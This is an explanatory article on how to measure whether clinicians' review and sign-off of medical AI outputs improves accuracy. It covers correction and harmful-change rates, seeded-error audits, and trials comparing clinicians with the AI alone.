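# Measuring whether clinician review of AI outputs adds value

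## What would it mean for a clinician's sign-off to add value?

Clinician review of AI outputs means that a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional checks what a medical AI system produces before anyone acts on it or files it. Hospitals use such systems to predict which patients will deteriorate, sort cases by urgency, read scans, and draft visit notes and replies to patients. The reviewer's approval, or sign-off, turns the output into a clinical decision or an entry in the record. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this review, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). Since September 1, 2025, Texas law has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all the records it generates, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. But guidance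 on clinical AI rarely explains how to tell whether the oversight is working, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out in discussing errors that clinicians and language models share.

When a risk model warns that a patient on a ward may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physician on duty either starts treatment or dismisses the warning. A clinician reading an image faces a similar choice. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist scanning a thyroid sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it means justifying in writing why the patient had no biopsy. The stakes are often lower with drafted messages. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who used AI drafts to answer questions about cataract surgery found most of them accurate, but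 some contained fasting instructions meant for general rather than local anaesthesia.

The counterfactual value of review is the difference between the result with the clinician's review and the result the same AI output would have led to without it. The value of the doctor's correction to the fasting advice therefore depends on what would have happened if the message had gone uncorrected. Perhaps the patient would have gone hungry for a morning, or perhaps a nurse would have corrected the advice at the next phone call. By this measure, a physician who carefully studies a correct alert for ten minutes and then accepts it has added nothing.

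Hospital records seldom contain both halves of that comparison. A single AI transcription workflow can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, a draft note and system logs, and Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) warns in-house lawyers that each carries its own retention and disclosure risks. Jim Flynn of the law firm Epstein Becker Green cautions that keeping too much of this material creates exposure in litigation. Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that in August 2026 a Washington State court refused a patient access to the recording of her own visit. Medical associations had argued in the case that only the physician's final note reflects professional judgment. The ruling gives clinics little reason to keep drafts for their own audits, though it does not stop them from doing so.

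Some researchers keep the AI drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes a Melbourne hospital study that collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each encounter. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with finalised text for 200 notes and noted that little earlier work had done so. A saved draft shows what the clinician changed, but not how the draft would have affected the patient if left unedited, because that version never took effect. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

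### Three arrangements to compare

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, distinguish three ways of reaching a decision, which carry over directly to medicine. Under *clinician alone*, the clinician works without AI. Under *AI alone*, the AI output takes effect without clinician review. Under *AI plus clinician*, the clinician works with the output or reviews it. A study that finds AI plus clinician more accurate than clinician alone shows that the AI helps the clinician. Only a comparison with AI alone can show whether the clinician improves on the AI output.

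Any such comparison needs a reference standard, an independent source of truth for scoring the decisions. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, built theirs from the readings of two experienced paediatric radiologists, follow-up images, the later clinical course and, where there was surgery, the surgeon's findings. They dropped 14 cases that stayed doubtful. The standard has to be independent because, if the signed reading served as the standard, AI plus clinician would be scored as correct every time by definition.

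A dermatology experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then after seeing the answer and citations of the AI system CORA. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians with AI were therefore almost 12 percentage points more accurate than physicians without it, but about 5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

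The tally of 110 against 23 starts from the physician's first answer. Measuring the value of review requires starting from the AI's answer, and on that tally the losses outnumber the gains. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 in which CORA was right. These figures are not an estimate of what sign-off does in a clinic, because the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice and the questions came from examination-style benchmarks.

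The clinician, the AI and the two together can also rank in other orders. In the fracture study by Ziegner and colleagues, the AI alone was 87% accurate, three residents alone about 88%, and the residents with the AI 90%. When the combination does better than either alone, as it did here, the result is called complementarity. In a randomised trial of bail decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm's recommendations left the judge's error rate unchanged and that the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, so keeping the judge added value. Accuracy can also fall when a human joins the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

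### Counting corrections and harmful changes

The value of review in accuracy terms comes down to three quantities. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *c*, the correction rate, be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and let *h*, the harmful-change rate, be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. With review, the correct results consist of the wrong outputs that the reviewer fixed, *e·c*, and the right outputs that the reviewer left right, (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*). Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives

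net gain = *e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*h*

Suppose a reviewer catches and fixes 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs the accounts then look like this:

| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27 | +1.3 points |
| 7% | 28 | 28 | about 0 |
| 3% | 12 | 29 | −1.7 points |

The same reviewer helps in the first row and does harm in the last because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. Errors fixed equal errors introduced when *e·c* = (1 − *e*)·*h*, or *e* = *h*/(*c* + *h*). With these numbers, that is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%.

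An error rate alone therefore cannot establish that review is needed. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that 5% of a model's discharge instructions were unsafe, and concludes that physician oversight is essential. That may be right, but 5% is only a value for *e*. With the *c* and *h* of the example, review at that error rate would lower accuracy by slightly less than one percentage point, so the case for review would have to rest on how dangerous the errors were. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, every AI output was correct, so the study could not measure whether physicians catch AI mistakes, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When the AI errs very often, the exact values of *c* and *h* hardly matter. For notes produced by speech recognition, the review article *For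 the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review.

Some models of human oversight leave out *h*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), for example, gives final accuracy as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the probability that the human detects and corrects an error. This is the formula above with *h* set to zero. Such models assume that a reviewer may fail to improve accuracy but never lowers it, which a hospital would want to test.

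*c* and *h* also change when the AI improves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, associates it with time pressure and heavy workloads. The agency also describes a vigilance decrement, in which clinicians who work with a model that rarely errs may grow less watchful and miss the few errors that do occur. Older research on visual search supports this concern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did. Spotting rare AI errors differs from spotting rare objects, but both involve searching for something that is seldom there.

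A modest drop in vigilance can turn review from a gain into a loss. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 8% and *c* stays at 40%, review still gains 0.4 points. If *c* also falls to 30%, review loses 0.4 points, and the break-even error rate rises from 7% to 9%. But a reviewer who defers more also spoils fewer correct outputs. With *c* at 20% and *h* at only 0.5%, review yields a tiny gain even at an error rate of 3%. A clinician who approves everything has a *c* and *h* of zero, so their review adds nothing.

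Clinicians sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its output, so agreement with a wrong output does not by itself prove automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation that compared physicians who could see the AI's suggestions with physicians who could not. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. When the AI ran in the background, hidden from physicians, their diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47. Much of the agreement was therefore shared error, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Shared error matters as much as bias for sign-off, because either one keeps *c* low.

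### Weighting errors by severity

So far every error has counted the same, but some medical errors do far more harm than others. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done *w* times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the net gain becomes *w·e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*h*. In the last row of the table, review corrected 12 outputs and introduced errors into 29. If *w* is 5, the 12 corrections prevent as much harm as 60 introduced errors would cause, so review reduces harm overall even though it lowers accuracy.

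The reversal can also go the other way, as in the fracture data of Ziegner and colleagues. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 92% (the share of true fractures it flagged) and a specificity of 83% (the share of fracture-free cases it left unflagged). The residents with AI had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. Fractures were present in 46% of the examinations, so in every 1,000 the AI alone would miss about 37 fractures and raise 92 false alarms, while the residents with AI would miss about 58 and raise 41. Adding the residents lowers the overall error rate by 3 percentage points, but it makes the result worse if a missed fracture is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The balance also depends on how the AI's doubtful findings are classified. The researchers counted them as fractures, and they made up 90% of the AI's false alarms.

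Review also has a cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a human should check an automated reading, given the cost of the check, the loss from an error and the errors that remain afterwards. The rule was developed for finance but also applies to clinical review. If the remaining errors include those the reviewer introduces, review is worthwhile under this rule only when the net gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. For example, if an error costs a hundred times as much as a check, review has to add more than one percentage point of accuracy. The reviewer at the top of the table adds 1.3 points, which is just above that threshold.

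### What a signature does besides catching errors

All of this treats the clinician as a source of information. The clinician's value is then only the information they add to what the AI already provides, which may be far less than their accuracy when working alone would suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes an AI's standalone value from its marginal value to an expert, and the two can differ greatly. The same reasoning applies to a clinician who reviews an AI's output.

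Sign-off also has purposes that an accuracy study does not measure. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Atiku found that the documents repeatedly treat the AI's text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it. This reassures patients, controls what enters the record and assigns professional accountability. A consent script from the University of Calgary both reassures patients and assigns accountability by having the clinician promise to check the draft and accept responsibility for it. But Atiku also found that the review itself was underspecified, and he calls for standards of reasonable verification and protected time to carry it out.

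A clinician who approves every output unread adds no accuracy but can still be held liable, which gives an injured patient a named, licensed person to hold to account. Toro-Tobon objects to this arrangement because it moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Trust is harder than liability to separate from performance. Patients often say they need a physician's oversight to trust medical AI, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, presumably because they believe the physician will notice mistakes. If *c* is close to zero, that belief is mistaken, even though the signature still reassures them.

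Green (2022) raised a similar objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies, most of them covering public agencies and courts. He argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it creates a false sense of security while letting vendors and agencies escape blame. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency should have to publish evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works.

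## How many planted errors do reviewing clinicians catch?

The evidence Green asked for is easiest to produce for the correction rate, *c*. An auditor plants a mistake, called a seeded error, in an AI output, passes the output to the clinician who would normally sign it, and checks whether the clinician corrects it. The auditor already knows the output is wrong, so nobody needs a biopsy or an expert panel to establish that.

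Airport security has long tested its staff this way. Software adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Screeners do not know which bags will contain a test image, so their scores closely reflect how they perform in ordinary work.

### Designing a seeded audit

The planted errors should resemble the AI tool's own errors, but published audits report different mixes of these. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. They sent 5,898 suspected errors to two AI models with instructions to refute as many as they defensibly could, and 618 survived. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a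 gap this large. When they changed only the instruction to the AI reviewer, the share of suspected errors it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that based its planted errors on this audit would therefore plant far fewer omissions than one that used the others.

The mix of planted errors matters because clinicians may miss omissions more easily than blunders. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated checker to 1,570 drafted replies, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones, and were less likely to contain another patient's data or an incomplete answer. But failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 messages, so it is weak evidence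 at most.

Someone then has to write the errors and decide how serious they are. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a radiology resident inserted up to seven errors into each of 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which to keep. Without clinical grading, an auditor can badly misjudge severity. In *RadMatch* (2026), a test of automated scoring for radiology reports, the researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the four radiologists who read the reports graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, since an extra finding in a report is often harmless.

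Clinicians also disagree about how severe errors are. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers assessed 117 examples of planted errors, with two reviewers per example. In 80.3% of assessments, the reviewer said the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the examples. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change care, and disagreed most about fabricated evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and excessive urgency. An audit that plants mainly wrong doses will be easier to score, but it will provide little evidence about more debatable errors.

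The clinicians should then review under their usual conditions, including the time pressure and the effort needed to make a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A simulation in which one click repairs the draft could therefore overstate how many errors physicians correct in a clinic where they have to reopen the chart and retype a paragraph.

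Scoring errors by severity shows how many dangerous errors reviewers miss, which an overall catch rate can hide. Suppose an auditor plants ten trivial errors and ten dangerous ones, and reviewers catch nine of the trivial errors and three of the dangerous ones. The overall catch rate is 60%, but the rate for dangerous errors is 30%. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, offers an existing scale on which physicians rated errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if uncorrected.

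### Twenty physicians and eighteen drafts

The audit closest to everyday sign-off is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, under the title *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). The physicians came from 13 clinical sites (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

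Four of the 18 drafts were wrong. One had a typing error in a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that each error was caught by only 5 to 7 of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%). Five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, while the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply containing an error. On average, participants missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

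Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine per draft) sent the faulty drafts unedited, but 13 to 15 missed each error. At least four physicians per draft therefore edited the reply and left the error in place, so an edit is weak evidence that the physician checked the content.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one. Asking clinicians whether they feel confident in their review is no substitute for testing it.

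The low catch rate is hard to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly lie between 11% and 47%. Four errors are also a small sample of what can go wrong in a message. And because the patients were fictitious, the physicians had no memory of them and no reason to worry about them.

### Catch rates in other tasks

Reviewers have done much better when their only task was to find mistakes. In a 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. The errors included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups, which a careful reader can often spot from the text alone.

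Reviewers catch fewer errors in harder material, even when they are looking for them. May and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and discordant laboratory values in simulated discharge summaries. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that oncology specialists found 47.8% of them on average, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. The comparison suggests that a second AI might proofread better than a specialist, though false positives and inappropriate corrections remain a concern, according to the article.

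The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

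| Audit | What the researchers planted | What the reviewers were doing | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Errors in 200 radiology reports | Looking for errors | 80% to 89% |
| May and colleagues | Errors in oncology discharge summaries | Looking for errors | 48% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms | Rating the images | 20% to 46%, by experience |
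| Biro and colleagues | Errors in 4 of 18 message drafts | Editing and sending replies | 25% to 35%, by error |

The pattern fits the idea that people find more mistakes when they are looking for them than when they are trying to finish a task. But the errors also differed between the studies, so the table cannot separate the two explanations. Hospitals should still be wary of applying a catch rate from a proofreading exercise to a busy inbox.

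Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound advice in every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and about 70% consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians did not have to approve the advice, so the trial shows how much errors mislead them but not how many they would catch if they had to sign off on it.

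Researchers can also track whether reviewers catch the AI's own errors, but serious ones may be too rare to estimate a catch rate. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who reviewed that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays that either an AI or a physician had drafted. Attending physicians then found slightly more fabricated content, most of it minor, in the AI-drafted summaries, so some of the AI's errors had evidently survived the editing.

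None of these seeded audits put errors into documents on their way to real patients. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors embedded in AI-drafted notes. It proposes simulated visits in which trainees correct notes with planted errors of increasing difficulty, and instructors score detection and correction by error type. Trainees would also rate their confidence in their own review and compare it with their scores, which might reduce the kind of misplaced trust that Biro's participants reported.

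### Estimating the errors that remain

A catch rate also allows an estimate of how many of the AI's own errors got through. Suppose an auditor plants 40 errors in a month's drafts. The clinicians find 24 of them, or 60%, and correct 18 further errors that the AI made by itself. If they catch the AI's errors at the same 60% rate, the 18 are 60% of the total, so the total is

18 × 40/24 = 30.

Twelve of the AI's errors have therefore passed into signed documents.

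The method comes from software testing. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly inserting errors into programs to train, motivate and assess the programmers who had to find them. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that showed its radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remained in a program.

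The calculation assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If the clinicians in the example caught only 40% of the AI's own errors, the 18 they corrected would be out of 45, and they would have missed 27 instead of 12. Planted errors may well be easier to find, because an auditor who needs to score them will tend to choose clear mistakes. If so, the calculation underestimates how many of the AI's own errors clinicians miss.

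Estimating each type of error separately makes the assumption more plausible. Suppose clinicians caught 16 of 20 planted false statements and eight of 20 planted omissions, and the 18 natural errors they corrected were eight false statements and ten omissions. The estimated totals are then 8 × 20/16 = 10 false statements and 10 × 20/8 = 25 omissions. That makes 35 natural errors, of which clinicians missed 17, although their overall catch rate for the 40 planted errors is still 60%.

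Chance adds more uncertainty, because finding 24 of 40 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate between about 45% and 74%. That range alone puts the total number of natural errors between 24 and 40. The count of 18 corrected errors is more certain, and a hospital that keeps its drafts can make it without planting anything. Those corrections are the review's benefit before subtracting any harm it did. The planted errors are used to estimate how many more errors a better review could have corrected.

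### How many reviews an audit needs

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, an audit needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² reviews of planted errors. For an expected rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 93 reviews.

This assumes that the reviews are independent. In practice, careful physicians catch more errors than hurried ones, so five reviews by one person provide less information than five reviews by different people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar one clinician's results are to each other. With *m* reviews per clinician, the required number of reviews is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For five reviews each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the audit needs about 130 reviews, or 26 clinicians with five planted errors each.

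Biro's simulation produced 80 such reviews, four from each physician. With the same correlation, they carry about as much information as 62 independent reviews, so the overall catch rate of one third has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A hospital that wants a separate rate for dangerous errors needs the full 130 reviews for those errors alone.

### How the audit changes what it measures

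The planting rate affects the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the visual search experiment described earlier, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Clinicians who review a tool that errs once in a hundred outputs may catch a smaller share of its errors than either group did. Biro and colleagues suspected that even their mix, with 14 sound drafts out of 18, had made the physicians less vigilant, but they could not test this because they gave every physician the same mix.

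Planting errors at a lower rate is more realistic but makes the audit take far longer. To collect 130 reviews of planted errors, an auditor needs 650 drafts if one in 5 contains a planted error, 2,600 if one in 20 does, and 13,000 if one in 100 does. Planted errors also add to the AI's own. If a tool errs in 2% of drafts and the auditor plants errors in another 5%, the tool appears to clinicians to be wrong 7% of the time.

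This side effect was useful in SAGE, because the artificial aircraft kept the operators alert for real ones. A hospital could get the same benefit by continuing to plant errors indefinitely, and the catch rate it measured would then describe its actual practice. If it stopped after a month, the measured rate might be higher than the rate its clinicians achieved afterwards.

Clinicians who know they are being scored may read more carefully than usual. That would make Biro's results more worrying, since physicians missed most of the errors even in a study. But clinicians may also read less carefully when the patients are invented, and nobody can tell from the simulation which effect was stronger. In live practice, a hospital could count how often clinicians correct the AI's own errors before and during an audit. A jump when the audit starts would suggest that the audit had changed their behaviour.

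Omissions are the hardest errors to plant convincingly. Unlike a wrong dose, a deleted sentence leaves no false statement on the page, so only someone who knows what happened at the visit can notice it. A simulation therefore has to give reviewers a recording or transcript, and checking a note against a transcript is a different task from checking it against one's memory of the patient.

It is also unclear when an omission counts as an error. The emergency department audit found six omissions in the AI drafts, but physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. Scoring those omissions as misses would have counted ordinary brevity as failed review. Biro's simulation avoided this problem because the drafts with omissions did not address symptoms that needed urgent care.

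### Planting errors in live practice

Planting errors in live clinical work would show what clinicians catch on a normal working day, but it puts false information into the care of real patients. If an audit plants 130 errors and clinicians catch 60%, they miss 52. At the catch rate in Biro's simulation, they would miss about 87. The audit therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on clinicians noticing the errors.

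For a message or a note, the software can keep a hidden record of each planted error and hold the document when the clinician signs it. It then shows the clinician the error and restores the original text before the message is sent or the note enters the record. Until then, other staff must not be able to read the altered draft, since a nurse might act on it. The software should reveal the error immediately after the clinician signs, because a physician who has read about an invented penicillin allergy may remember it at the patient's next visit.

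Some errors are too dangerous to plant even with this protection. If an auditor suppresses a true sepsis alert, the delay may harm the patient before there is any signature for the software to intercept. Replaying past cases is safer. In radiology, an auditor could add an archived scan with a known diagnosis to the worklist under a fictitious name, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Reading the scan would still take the radiologist's time and make a real patient further down the list wait longer.

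Clinicians should know that the programme exists, even if they do not know which outputs it has altered. They also need to know who will see their scores. A physician who fears discipline might start rewriting sound drafts to look thorough.

A catch rate would not reveal that damage, because it measures *c*, while the net gain from review also depends on the harmful-change rate, *h*. Biro and colleagues' primary outcome was whether physicians dealt with the errors, so their catch rates do not show what those physicians did to the 14 sound drafts. *RadMatch* offers a little evidence on false alarms. Its radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of 16 reports without planted errors, and called none of them significant. But logging an error in a research exercise is different from rewriting a correct message to a patient. To estimate *h*, an audit also has to check what clinicians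 do to correct outputs.

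## Is a clinician reviewing AI more accurate than the AI alone?

Comparing the accuracy of the AI's output with that of the clinician's final decision on the same cases measures the combined effect of the clinician's corrections and harmful changes. A study needs only the AI's output for each case, the clinician's decision after seeing it, and a reference standard for scoring both.

Many of the trials that people cite on this question let clinicians consult an AI while forming their own judgment. Sign-off is a different task, in which the clinician sees the AI's finished answer and has to approve, change or reject it. A physician who consults a chatbot can ask it a poor question or stop asking too early. If physicians with a chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone, they may therefore have rejected its good answers or never seen them.

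### Trials in which clinicians consulted an AI

The best-known result comes from a trial in which physicians could consult an AI. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and the other half had only those resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had written it. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

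Physicians in the GPT-4 group never saw the answers that scored 92%. The researchers produced those answers by refining a prompt over several rounds and entering it with the full case and its questions, while each physician typed whatever seemed useful. The gap between 92% and 76% therefore reflects both how the physicians prompted GPT-4 and how they judged its responses. The 92% also comes from only three runs through six cases, and Goh and colleagues formally compared it only with the scores of physicians who had no AI (a difference of 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30). They suggested that training in prompting might help, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations for the gap.

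Members of the same research group then reused the cases to test whether a better-designed exchange between clinician and AI would close the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's and set out where they disagreed. They randomised 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw it before averaged 85%, and those who saw it after averaged 82%. The answers the second group wrote before seeing any AI output averaged 75%.

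The AI alone scored 87%, which was not statistically significantly different from the clinicians' scores. (The abstract gives 90%, apparently the median.) In this trial, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the scores are equal. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same trial, explains that the AI-alone score comes from just 30 responses and that the trial was sized to detect a 10-point difference between the two AI groups. Clinicians could have added a few points to the AI's score or taken a few away without the trial detecting it.

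The AI-first group is fairly close to a test of review, because the 30 responses were a random sample of those that this group's clinicians had seen. The clinicians started from AI answers that scored about 87%, and their final answers scored 85%. But they were writing their own answers rather than approving the AI's. The AI also offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, while the form had room for three of each, so even a clinician who agreed with everything had to choose which to include.

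In the AI-second group, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. Like the tally in the dermatology experiment, this measures the value of the AI's advice, not of the clinician's review. The AI's second opinion was also not very independent. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers were in the same prompt. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

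In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened. The assistant displayed suggestions in 140 of them. After adjustment, the physicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with suggestions displayed and 62.3% of those without. With the suggestions, physicians were not significantly more or less accurate than the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial gain or loss, and the researchers concluded only that they had not established any synergy.

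The physicians' first-choice diagnoses look less favourable. In the 140 consultations where physicians saw the AI's suggestions, the AI's main suggestion was right 89 times and the physicians' first choice was right 79 times. In 73 of those 79, the physician agreed with a correct suggestion. Physicians therefore passed over a correct suggestion 16 times, and were right in at most six of the 51 consultations where the AI was wrong. When the AI's suggestions were hidden, the same subtraction gives at most 14 correct diagnoses in the 47 consultations where the AI was wrong. The counts are small and the researchers did not run this comparison, but it suggests that seeing wrong suggestions led physicians away from some correct diagnoses.

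### A direct test of review

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested an arrangement much closer to sign-off. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers asked four radiologists to act as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each second reader, they randomly assigned half the women to a first read by a commercial AI and half to a first read by one of five other radiologists. They also randomised whether the second reader knew if the first read came from the AI or a radiologist.

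The first read appeared as boxes around suspicious areas, in the same format regardless of its source. The second reader could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add more, and that decision was final. The researchers scored each breast separately, using biopsy results and two years of normal follow-up as the reference standard.

| First read by | Stage | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
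| AI | Before review | 74.0% | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| AI | After review | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | Before review | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After review | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

Clinician review made the AI's reads almost 7 percentage points more accurate. The abstract presents the post-review figures as the AI's own, so someone who reads only the abstract would miss the improvement.

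Nearly all of the gain came from dismissing false alarms. In a screening population where 0.6% have cancer, the AI alone would recall about 288 of every 1,000 women for further tests, going by its sensitivity and specificity. Sossavi and colleagues estimate 208 recalls after review. Review would barely change the number of cancers found, which is about five of the six present. When a radiologist had read first, the second reader mostly found missed cancers, which raised sensitivity by 6 points but barely changed overall accuracy.

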